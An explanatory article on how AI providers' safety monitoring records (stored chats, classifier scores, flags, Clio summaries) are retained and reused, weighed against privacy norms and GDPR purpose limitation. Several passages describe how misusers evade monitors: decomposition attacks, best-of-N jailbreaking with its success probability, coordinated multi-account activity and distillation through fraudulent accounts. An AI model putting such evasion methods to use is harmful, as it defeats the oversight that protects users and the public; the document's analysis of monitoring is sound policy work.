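# Reuse of AI safety monitoring data for training, advertising and surveillance

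## What safety monitoring records and what counts as reuse

Companies that run large language models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use software and staff to check how people use them. This safety monitoring looks for fraud, malware, help with weapons, sexual material involving children, and signs that someone may be about to hurt themselves or others. The resulting safety records consist of stored conversations, scores, reviewers' labels and account information.

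Safety records could also help train a commercial model, predict what a person might buy, support a police investigation or reveal what a competitor is building. Reuse means any use of safety records or safety tools for a purpose other than the one for which the provider (the company that runs the model) collected or built them. The same stored message can be reused in ways that are barely controversial and in ways that would alarm most users.

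### From one prompt to an account history

Suppose a bank employee is preparing a course on phishing and asks a chatbot to write a convincing fake email from the bank. A safety classifier, which is a model that scores a prompt or reply for a kind of harm, processes the exchange as it happens. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at the same time, each a version of Claude with special instructions or extra training, and each checking for a different kind of harm. This step leaves one or more scores.

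A score has no effect until it reaches a threshold and triggers a flag, which marks a conversation or account that may break the rules and that the provider should keep or review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives this mechanism in general form. Its monitor rates messages for suspicion from 1 to 10, and the first flag occurs at message $t^* = \min\{t : \sigma_t \geq \theta\}$, the earliest message whose score $\sigma_t$ reaches the threshold $\theta$.

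The operator can set $\theta$ according to how many false alarms its reviewers have time to check. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent text, which can easily outnumber the misuse because misuse is rare. In a hypothetical case where 100 of 100,000 conversations are misuse, a monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. The bank employee may well be among the 999. Stored flagged text can therefore be mostly innocent, which matters for any decision about what else it may be used for.

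A flagged exchange then goes to review. At Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Azure cloud, another AI model usually reviews it first, and an employee steps in if that model is not confident enough. At OpenAI, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff look at the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can find a violation, escalate the case for closer study or dismiss it. A reviewer who saw the rest of the phishing course would probably dismiss it. Whatever they decide, the review can attach a human judgement to a piece of text, and a developer needs such judgements to train a better classifier.

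If the flag stands, the provider can act on the reply or the account. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt (the standing text the model receives with the user's words), stop the reply, warn the user or close the account. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* also describes more sensitive filters for people who repeatedly break the rules. It removes these filters after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. The filters require a history of past violations, and banning a user's other accounts requires information that links them to one person.

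The last step looks across sessions and accounts, because some misuse is invisible in a single message. In what Pramod and colleagues call a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In one of their test conversations an AI agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and sends off the stolen data only at message 68. Another trick, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives as a reason for storing text, is to send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. (That document set a 30-day storage rule for the company's most capable models, which Anthropic has since withdrawn, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.)

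To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the whole account. It also compares unusual activity with typical use and checks its findings against outside sources such as industry reports. Microsoft scores patterns by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems deliberate. Looking for patterns creates the strongest need to store data, and it produces something close to a profile.

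### Four things open to reuse

The most obvious data to reuse is the stored text of prompts, replies and uploaded files. It is also the most informative, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and families.

Safety monitoring also records inferences, which are conclusions about a person that the person never typed, such as a fraud score or an estimated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals behind its age estimate, including general conversation topics, hours of use and how long the account has existed. The system can treat someone as under 18 even if they gave an adult date of birth at signup. An inference takes up almost no space and is easy to combine with other data. It can be wrong, and it may remain after the chat is deleted. Christakis (2026) compared the terms of five chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and counted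 safety flags and classifier outputs as part of a user's data, along with the conversation itself. That seems right, because a definition limited to the text would exclude inferences, which can reveal a lot about a person in very few characters.

The classifier can also be reused, even without stored conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models that sort messages according to a policy written by the developer, such as one about fraud. Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety* notes that the models can also do labelling unrelated to safety. A developer could presumably write a policy that picks out people who are thinking of buying a car, and rules about deleting old text would not prevent this.

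Lastly, monitoring requires that staff have access to private content, and access set up for one purpose can be used for others. OpenAI gives a single list of reasons why authorised staff and contractors may look at consumer content: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving models unless the user has opted out in the settings. The company limits access to those who need it and logs every instance. Microsoft describes narrower access. Its reviewers can see only content that the system has already flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. They retrieve it by request number from secured workstations, and a team manager has to approve the access. Christakis recommends that providers give users separate controls for safety, analytics and training, which would at least make it visible when access given for one purpose is used for another.

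### Near, middle and far

Reuse can be sorted by how far it is from the data's original purpose of catching misuse. Near reuse still helps catch misuse, as when reviewers' labels from last year's fraud cases train a better fraud detector. Intermediate reuse serves the product as a whole, such as training a general model or studying what customers do with it. Far reuse has nothing to do with misuse or with making the model work, such as advertising, selling the data or acting against a customer that is also a competitor.

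The line between near and middle reuse is not always clear. When monitoring turns up harmful outputs, Anthropic's safety staff can work with its training teams to update reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. This is hard to classify because the aim is a safer Claude, but Claude is also the product the company sells. Someone who takes the first purpose to be "safety" will say that this is not reuse at all, while someone who takes it to be "finding out whether this user broke the rules" will say that the data is already serving a somewhat different purpose. The answer depends largely on how broadly the first purpose is worded, and the provider usually words it. European data-protection law puts some limits on this through purpose limitation, the rule that personal data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one.

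Disclosure to outsiders can fall almost anywhere on the scale. Warning the police of an attack that monitoring has uncovered is roughly what the monitoring was for, while giving the same records to a litigant in an unrelated dispute falls outside that purpose. More distant reuse is not always more harmful. When a contractor reads an intimate conversation to improve a self-harm classifier, that is near reuse, but the person who wrote the conversation might still mind it more than an advertisement chosen using a broad category.

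A slow drift along this scale is usually called function creep. Hundreds of publications a year used the term, but the legal scholar Koops writes in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper work that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute.

The definition separates creep from ordinary change. A fraud classifier that learns to recognise a new kind of scam is still doing the same job. But a company might first use its scores to choose which chats a person reviews, then which accounts get stricter filters, then which customers may use the newest model, and finally which customers the sales team calls. Each step looks like a small extension of the one before, and by the end the system ranks customers without anyone having decided that it should. In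 Koops's terms, the change looks linear but is not. If the company had announced a customer-ranking system on the first day, the change would have been just as large, but people could have seen it and argued about it.

Koops also observes that "function creep" is a pejorative phrase used to make an argument. People who use it assert that a change in kind was accepted as if it were only a change in degree, and they call for the debate that did not happen. Using the phrase does not settle how that debate should end, since some function creep may turn out to be worthwhile.

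An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues that function creep is normal. It says the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so anyone who holds data should expect it to be repurposed. The technical part of this argument is hard to dispute when OpenAI gives away a classifier built to apply whatever policy a developer writes. This flexibility makes reuse easier, but whether a company reuses its data also depends on its contracts, the law and what its customers will accept.

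### How long the records last

How long a company keeps data determines how long most reuse remains possible. Suppose the bank employee used the consumer version of Claude and deleted the chat the same evening. The chat would disappear from the employee's visible history immediately, and Anthropic would delete its own copy within 30 days unless the request had been flagged. If it had been flagged, Anthropic may keep the prompt and reply for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?* as of July 2026.

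The score could therefore exist for up to five years without the text that produced it, and nobody could check that text to see whether the flag was a mistake. The automated flag triggers retention under the policy, which mentions no shorter period for flags that a human reviewer dismisses.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same two-year and seven-year limits for business customers. By default, though, Anthropic deletes text sent through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to call the model, within 30 days, while it keeps a consumer's chats until the consumer deletes them. For comparison, OpenAI gives its retention periods in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its developer documentation.

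| Service | Ordinary text | Flagged text | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |
| Claude, API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |
| ChatGPT, consumer | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | No fixed limit; longer if security or legal obligations require it | No separate period |
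| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs | No fixed limit; longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | In the same logs as the text |

Anthropic's stated retention periods of two and seven years are longer than OpenAI's default, but OpenAI also has an exception with no end date. Anthropic has open-ended exceptions too, for legal duties, disputes and violations of its rules, so it can keep some data for longer than the stated periods. Under an older version of its policy, Anthropic kept scores for seven years for all products, whether or not a chat was flagged. The current version applies the seven years to flagged chats and gives no period for the scores of other chats.

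Some business customers can avoid most of this through zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the provider will not store prompts and replies after answering. OpenAI, for example, still keeps images from ZDR customers for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material.

All of these statements describe what a company allows itself to do. OpenAI lists abuse investigation and model improvement together, but this does not show that text stored for one purpose has ever been used for the other. The ConductAtlas copy of Anthropic's privacy policy allows some chats to be used for model improvement even after an opt-out, but does not show how many are used this way. Promises not to sell user data call for the same caution. All five providers in Christakis's comparison make such a promise in some form, but he says that he studied public documents and did not audit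 what happens inside the companies.

People who accept these facts still disagree about what should follow from them. Some think providers may use safety records for other purposes if they tell users and give them a real chance to refuse. Others think notice and choice protect too few people, so rules should limit safety data to safety purposes regardless of what users have agreed to. A third group has little faith in promises of either kind and wants systems that leave no data to reuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* goes partway toward this by previewing monitoring that looks for patterns across interactions but does not let OpenAI's staff read the content.

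## The case for wider use with notice and choice

Supporters of wider use point out that a provider has to keep some conversations to catch misuse. They argue that these records can also improve classifiers, show the public how people use AI and help pay for free chatbots. Different groups support different parts of this case. Anthropic's researchers defend storing and studying records, and OpenAI and Microsoft tell users that their chats improve the product. Some survey evidence suggests that users care more about whether they consent to the use of their data than about what it is used for.

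### Attacks that no single message reveals

Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends many variations of one prompt, shows why Anthropic wants to compare requests. If each variation has a probability $p$ of getting past the safeguards, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A monitor that discards each request after scoring it cannot detect the repetition, but stored requests would show a run of near-identical prompts long before the 300th attempt.

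Splitting a task over several accounts is harder to catch, because even the full history of one account can look innocent. One account might ask for an email in a bank's style, another for a login page and a third for a script that sorts names and passwords. Someone has to compare the accounts to see the phishing campaign. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at Anthropic in which the paper's analysis tool found a large group of conversations where many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them.

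Companies that want to copy a model's abilities into their own models often collect its answers through networks of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Criminals also use logins stolen from business customers, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes these thefts as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

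All this makes a convincing case for storing the data but a weaker one for reusing it, because comparing requests to catch an attacker is what safety records are for. It also doesn't obviously justify long storage. Anthropic's own rule for this purpose, since withdrawn, required keeping data for only 30 days. The company's newer plan for business customers puts the data in cloud systems that the customer controls, so the provider may not need to hold it at all.

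Supporters of wider use can argue that if conversations will be stored for weeks anyway, using them a second time adds less risk than collecting the same data afresh. This seems right for theft and leaks, which depend mostly on whether the data exists, but less so for profiling, which depends on what the company does with the data.

### Finding a classifier's mistakes

The need to improve classifiers is a stronger link between safety and reuse. Published evidence supports the claim that real conversations expose mistakes that invented examples would probably miss. Supporters often go further and claim that real misuse is the best training material for classifiers. This is plausible, because attackers try things that no test writer would think of, but the published evidence does not show it.

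Tamkin and colleagues looked for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers in a random sample of 500,000 conversations. They had Claude rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5, then compared the average rating for each group of similar conversations with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements helped reveal the classifiers' mistakes. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with questions about network security, and players of *Dungeons & Dragons* discussing their monsters' combat statistics. They also flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

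The researchers treated Claude's ratings as the correct answer, so some of these apparent mistakes may be Claude's. But in a separate check on 200 conversations, its ratings were close to those of human reviewers. The false alarms show that ordinary users can gain from this kind of reuse. The bank employee would be better off with a classifier whose developers had tested it on real security questions.

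A very narrow statement of purpose could also hinder safety monitoring, because people searching for problems they haven't yet imagined can't say precisely which records they will need. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and its staff accepted that they could not foresee every way people might abuse it. They therefore ran their analysis over a large sample of the conversations in which Claude operated a computer, and used the results to adjust their safety measures.

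None of this requires a company to train a model on the conversations themselves. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a speaker from Anthropic who explained how the company made Claude less likely to refuse harmless requests. Staff looked at the topics people raised, then hired people to write examples on those topics and generated more artificially. The speaker said they did not use the actual conversations. This weakens the claim that a provider must choose between training on private chats and leaving its tools unimproved, though it doesn't prove that such examples work as well as real conversations.

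### Learning how people use AI

Clio ("Claude insights and observations", now called Anthropic Insights) is the tool behind these findings. It also supports the argument that safety records can serve the public, because it finds patterns in large numbers of conversations without any employee reading them.

Claude reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as a request for help fixing a dishwasher, leaving out names and other identifying details. A second model converts each description into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the descriptions into $k$ groups. It adjusts the centres of the groups to reduce $\sum_i \min_j \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$, the total squared distance from each description to its nearest centre, where $x_i$ is the embedding of description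 $i$ and $\mu_j$ is the centre of group $j$. The software discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Claude names and summarises the remaining groups, and a final automated check removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts see only the summaries and the size of each group.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these steps on 5,000 conversations. An automated checker judged that about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the short descriptions and none of the group summaries contained private information. Outside tests have given mixed results. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz extracted private details from a local copy of Clio by planting chats in it. Anthropic calls this attack possible but extremely difficult in practice. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026),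 a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the group summaries that Anthropic planned to publish, and failed.

Anthropic keeps its values of $k$ secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go undetected. Any policy based on notice faces a similar difficulty, since a provider that fully described its safety tools would help abusers evade them.

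The results can be valuable to people outside the company. Anthropic (2026) reports that in spring 2026 three outside groups used the tool to design and run their own studies of Claude, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but it could not stop them from publishing inconvenient findings. A group at Stanford found that more than half of the conversations involved people handing over work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. This would be hard to learn from public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use. Anthropic argues in its appendix that "sharing no data at all leaves the world navigating this technological change blind."

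One analysis can also serve several purposes. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. At those rates, 250,000 conversations would include about 14,000 on these topics and five violations. A search for rare misuse therefore produces a lot of information about everybody else, and supporters of wider use would say that publishing a summary of it is better than discarding it.

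### Did Clio change its purpose?

Someone who knows Clio as a safety tool, used for work such as banning networks of spam accounts, might call its use in social and economic research function creep. One outside group, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, used it to estimate how much time coding agents save. Anthropic's own economics team analysed 207,000 research sessions for the company's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026).

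Anthropic announced from the start that Clio would serve both to study how people use Claude and to improve safety. Its original description of Clio begins with insight into everyday use and then adds that the tool is "also already helping us improve our safety measures". Tamkin and colleagues likewise wrote in 2024 that Clio could make systems safer and could help the company understand and improve its product. Clio is therefore a poor example of function creep in Koops's sense, which goes unnoticed while it happens. The range of studies has grown a good deal, and outsiders can now take part, but the company said early on that it would study usage and share its findings.

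Anthropic uses two versions of Clio. In the version for safety work, staff turn off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and they can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised employees can see those results. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes both versions to users, but doesn't mention the safety version until the last paragraph. A user who is happy to be one of thousands in a study of homework help hasn't thereby agreed to the version that can identify them.

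Anthropic also uses research results in its safety work. If a study finds a group of people seeking help with something forbidden, Anthropic gives the summary data to its safeguards team. This is a fairly mild kind of reuse, but it makes it harder to describe research and monitoring as separate activities.

### Paying for free access

Chatbots cost money to run, and many people use them without paying. Supporters of wider use argue that a company can fund a free version by using chats to improve the product it sells, or by showing advertising, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. Without that income, the service might be available only to people who can afford a subscription. An adult who understands the arrangement may reasonably prefer it to paying.

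Providers tend to emphasise the shared benefit. OpenAI labels its training setting "Improve the model for everyone" and tells users that leaving it on makes ChatGPT better for them and for others. Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues regard OpenAI's wording as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing, and they point out that neither company's statement mentions the risks. Still, speakers of less common languages could benefit, since a developer may have few other sources of everyday text in those languages.

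It is less clear whether informed users would accept the bargain. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reviews earlier studies, which found that people tolerate more leakage of their data in return for a more useful service. It also reports that users often misunderstand where their data goes, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if they knew.

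*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. On average, they were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history, email or devices in exchange for better features, or even for a subscription worth $200 a month. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances, and on average they doubted that their conversations would stay private. These answers count against the idea that people will willingly trade away more of their data. They don't settle whether people would accept advertising next to a free chatbot, which is a smaller request.

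### Do users care about purpose?

The same survey contains the best evidence for relying on notice and choice. Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how worrying each one was. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the data, what it was for, whether the user had consented, and whether the data had been anonymised. The purposes included fighting terrorism, training future models, personalising advertising and studying the risks of AI.

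Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details changed people's ratings, but the purpose and the recipient had no detectable effect. If users generally think this way, asking their permission would address their concerns better than a rule that permits safety research and forbids advertising.

That conclusion needs some caution. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may have objected to all sharing, whatever the purpose, or that the study's categories missed the distinctions they cared about. The scenarios also described conversations going to another organisation, such as a hospital or an insurance company, and people might react differently when a provider reuses records internally. Even if consent matters most to users, it helps them only if they have the chance to give or refuse it.

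### What the policies offer

In 2025, King and colleagues examined what six US developers tell users about their data: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents, starting with each company's main privacy policy and following the links to other policies and help pages. They sorted the contents by hand into categories drawn mostly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second researcher checked each person's work. This method is right for studying notice because it shows what companies tell users, but it can't show what happens to the data.

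The study found that all six companies appear to train models on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is thinner for Amazon, whose written policies don't discuss AI training, so the study relied on a notice inside its chatbot. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic offered an opt-out, while Meta gave no clear way to refuse. The study is inconsistent about Google, listing an opt-out in its table but grouping the company with Meta in its text. If specialists have trouble telling whether a choice exists, most customers probably won't find it.

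The documents were another obstacle. The researchers needed six of them to understand OpenAI's practices alone, and in nearly every case the secondary pages described uses of data that the main policy left out. Several companies changed their policies during the study. Most of the companies email customers about major changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary pages.

Defaults matter because most people never change them. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had agreed. It then switched to training on them unless the consumer refuses. Under the policies that King and colleagues read, chats were stored for 30 days for people who refused and five years for everyone else. Providers generally leave business customers' data out of training unless those customers ask to include it. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. It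 poses a problem for the view that reuse is a fair exchange for access, because consumers who pay for a subscription can face the same default as those who don't.

The default also affects what a company can mean by "opted in". For METR's study, Anthropic sampled only people it described as having opted in to letting the company use their data to improve its models. With a setting that is on by default, some of those people may never have touched it. Anthropic does not describe an opt-in condition for the ordinary Claude chats that the two university groups studied.

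### What users understand

Even a clear policy does little if people misunderstand it. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, studied UK chatbot users' knowledge of privacy, their concerns and their behaviour. According to the summary in *Beyond PII* (2025), they found that people made little use of privacy controls, and that many had mistaken expectations about opting out of training and deleting data. Britain's general data-protection law requires companies to inform people, but that duty evidently isn't enough to make them understand.

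Mistakes about deletion matter especially for safety records. A bank employee who deletes a flagged chat has good reason to think it is gone, but the provider may still hold it. An opt-out from training is also easy to misread because it doesn't stop safety monitoring.

People also find it hard to foresee what a company could infer about them. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), King imagines someone asking for heart-friendly recipes. The company's software might classify that person as having a health problem and show them advertisements for medication, and the classification might eventually reach an insurer. This is a fear, not a documented case, but someone who accepted "personalisation" when asking for recipes would hardly have agreed to those uses.

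### Could better controls repair this?

Supporters of notice and choice can reply that these are fixable faults in the way companies ask. Several of King and colleagues' own recommendations fit this reply. They want developers to ask before training on chats, to filter out personal information by default, and to explain their practices in standard, readable formats. They also mention the temporary chats that OpenAI and Google offer, which the companies delete sooner and don't use for training. Separate controls of the kind Christakis proposes could also let someone accept public research and refuse advertising.

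Notice and choice are a good answer to much of the criticism. The poor state of current policies shows that companies have offered weak choices, and people may well use better ones. The survey by Tran and colleagues gives some reason to expect that users would welcome them. But if most people keep the default, companies would have to accept far less data from asking first than from an opt-out, and a provider that depends on the data for income has a reason to keep the question hard to find.

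A provider can let people choose what happens to their safety monitoring records, but it can't let them refuse the monitoring itself, because fraudsters would opt out. The choice about records matters most to people whose chats a classifier has flagged, but they may not know about the flag.

Better controls would also not help people who appear in a conversation without taking part in it. If the bank employee pastes in a real customer's complaint to make the phishing example more convincing, that customer gets no notice and has no setting to change.

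## The case for limiting safety data to safety purposes

People who want to limit safety data to safety purposes start from cases where people have no choice about being monitored. When a bank employee pastes a customer's complaint into a monitored chat, for example, neither the employee nor the customer can refuse the monitoring. Supporters of the limit see monitoring as an intrusion that users tolerate for a particular reason, and they think that reason should limit what the provider may do with the results. European law contains a rule of this kind. American federal law mostly doesn't, though it penalises companies that break their promises.

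### Permission for a reason

Airline passengers let security officers search their bags because someone might be carrying a weapon. If the officers also gave the airport's shops a list of what they had seen, passengers could reasonably object, even if the list harmed nobody, because they had agreed only to a search for weapons.

Someone who accepts software checking their chats for fraud has not agreed to let a sales team learn from those chats. The objection to reuse is stronger when people can't refuse the check, because the stated purpose is then its only justification. The same objection arises outside AI. Telecommunications privacy law limits what phone companies may do with call records, and Twitter and Facebook faced the same complaint when they targeted advertising using phone numbers that people had provided for account security.

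Another argument is that a provider that earns money from safety records has an incentive to collect more of them, and keep them longer, than safety requires. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a seven-year retention period was set for safety or for profit. This is a prediction, and it doesn't depend on any AI company having done so.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains why the passengers have a complaint. On this view, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. Five things describe any transfer: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition on which it passes, such as confidentiality or a legal duty. A patient's diagnosis properly goes to a doctor in confidence. If the doctor passes it to the patient's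 employer, the recipient and the condition both change, and the doctor violates the patient's privacy even though the diagnosis was never a complete secret.

In the phishing chat, the employee sends the text, the bank's customer is one of the people it is about, and the provider receives it on the condition that it may check for misuse. If the provider's advertising team then uses the record, the recipient is formally the same company, but the condition has changed. Already having the data is therefore a poor defence of reuse.

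Nissenbaum accepts that a new use of data can be justified, even against custom, if it serves the aims of the setting better than the old practice did. Training a detector to stop flagging innocent security courses might well qualify. But chatbots are too new to have settled customs. Users might compare them to a doctor, a search engine or a shop, and each comparison suggests different norms. In practice, the norms come largely from the provider's own statement of why it monitors.

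Tran and colleagues designed their survey around this theory, but found that purpose and recipient had no detectable effect on people's ratings, which fits the theory poorly. A defender can reply that respondents who dislike all sharing would want any safety exception to be narrow.

### The European rule

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and forbids it to process the data later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. This principle, set out in Article 5(1)(b), is called purpose limitation. A new purpose can be different without being incompatible. Scientific research and statistics do not count as incompatible if the company takes suitable steps to protect the people concerned. This probably helps Anthropic to publish counts of political conversations,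 for example.

A company also needs a legal ground for using the data. For safety monitoring, this is usually "legitimate interests", which applies only if the company has a genuine interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the person concerned do not outweigh it.

The GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles but aren't binding, recognise fraud prevention as a legitimate interest where the processing is strictly necessary. They also recognise network and information security, including protection against unauthorised access and malicious code, where the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A provider that looks for stolen logins or phishing campaigns therefore has a fairly strong case. Help with weapons and threats of self-harm don't fit either description exactly, so the provider has to make the general argument for a legitimate interest,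 which shouldn't be difficult when lives are at stake. The provider would find it harder to show that it strictly needs to keep a fraud score for seven years after a reviewer has dismissed the flag.

However, the legal basis of legitimate interests does little to separate safety from other uses. The recital that covers fraud also accepts that direct marketing may be a legitimate interest. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites legitimate interests both for training its models and for preventing misuse where the law does not require the company to do so. The separation therefore has to come mostly from the compatibility test.

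Article 6(4) gives five factors for that test:

- how closely the old and new purposes are linked
- the context in which the company collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could mean for the person
- what safeguards exist, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The list is not exhaustive, and the company does not have to apply the test if the person consents to the new use or a suitable law authorises it. The EU's national data-protection regulators had jointly published similar factors in 2013 and stressed that the answer depends on all the circumstances. Britain keeps a restated version of the test in its *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016).

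### The Digi case

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained the test in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). Digi is a Hungarian internet and television company. After a server failure in April 2018, it copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct errors, then failed to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker told Digi he had accessed the data of some 322,000 people. The Hungarian data-protection authority fined the company 100 million forints, or about €248,000.

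The judges held that making the copy was further processing, even though the data never left the company. They left the final decision on compatibility to the Hungarian court but indicated that the tests would probably pass. Errors in the database could disrupt the service customers had signed up for, and they would expect the company to fix those errors. The judges found no sign that the data was sensitive or that the tests had harmed anyone. They read the five factors as requiring a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes.

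However, a company may not keep such a database for longer than the tests and corrections require, and the judges considered it irrelevant that Digi had forgotten to delete it.

Copying flagged chats to find out why a fraud detector makes mistakes is quite similar to Digi's tests. The ruling gives a provider a good argument for making the copy, but the provider would have to delete it once the work is finished.

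Lawyers read the case differently. *The CJEU Delves into Purpose and Storage Limitation in Digi* (2022), a case note, stresses the expectation of a concrete link between purposes. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, a law firm's account of what followed in Hungary, treats the factors as examples and suggests that meeting even one may be enough. On that reading, a provider with good encryption could reuse almost any data, which is hard to reconcile with the judges' insistence on a close link. The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* notes that little guidance on the factors has appeared since the GDPR.

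### One flagged chat, three uses

Suppose a classifier flags the bank employee's chat, which includes the customer's name and complaint. A reviewer dismisses the flag, but the provider keeps the chat because its policy allows it to store flagged text to prevent misuse. The provider then considers three new uses.

| Factor | Training a misuse detector | Training a general model | Choosing an advertisement |
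|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the original purpose | Close | Partial, since some training makes the model safer | None |
| Context | Someone who knows about the monitoring would expect it | Depends on the training setting and how well the provider explained it | Few people would expect a fraud check to affect advertising |
| Nature of the data | A customer's name and complaint, and a suspicion of fraud | The same | The same, plus a guess about the employee's interests |
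| Consequences | Few for the employee, and perhaps fewer false alarms | The model might repeat personal details | Profiling, and possibly a revealing advertisement |
| Safeguards | Remove names, limit access, delete the copy afterwards | Remove names, leave out flagged chats | Use only broad categories |
| Likely result | Compatible | Disputed | Incompatible |

The misuse detector is the easiest case, but Article 6(4) singles out data about criminal offences as a reason for caution. Lawyers could disagree about whether "suspected fraud" beside someone's name is such data or only a computer's guess. A detector needs the text and the reviewer's correction but not the employee's identity, so the provider can avoid most of this problem by leaving the identity out.

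The provider's lawyer could argue that the general model is the one fraudsters try to misuse, so teaching it to distinguish a phishing course from a phishing campaign is safety work. The employee's lawyer would reply that the same training also makes the model better at writing emails, an improvement the provider then sells. The employee's settings could decide the matter, because someone who has switched training off has made clear that they don't expect their data to be used for it, and the provider would need a very good reason to use it anyway.

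Advertising is the hardest use to defend. An advertisement for a security course might not bother the employee, but software could use the same record to classify the employee as interested in committing fraud. Safeguards would reduce the harm, but they would not create a link between safety monitoring and advertising. The provider could still ask for consent, and clear consent to this particular use would make the compatibility test unnecessary.

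These results depend partly on what the chat contains. If it had been about suicidal thoughts, it would contain health data, which the GDPR forbids companies to process unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The provider would then need more than a close link, even to train a better self-harm detector. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a practitioner's guide, adds that the test gets stricter as the possible consequences for the person become more serious.

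### How broad is "safety"?

Most of the disagreement over the general model comes from how broadly the provider words its first purpose. OpenAI's European policy shows how easily a single purpose can cover both safety and product improvement, since one of its reasons for training on users' content is to improve the models' "general capabilities and safety".

European law limits, to some extent, how broadly a company can word its purposes for collecting data. The company must identify those purposes by the time it collects the data and state them clearly, as the Court of Justice of the EU explained in *Digi*. European data protection regulators warned in 2013 that "IT security", without more detail, would usually be too vague a purpose. "Safety" alone seems at least as vague, because it could refer to the user, the public, the company's computers or the long-term development of AI.

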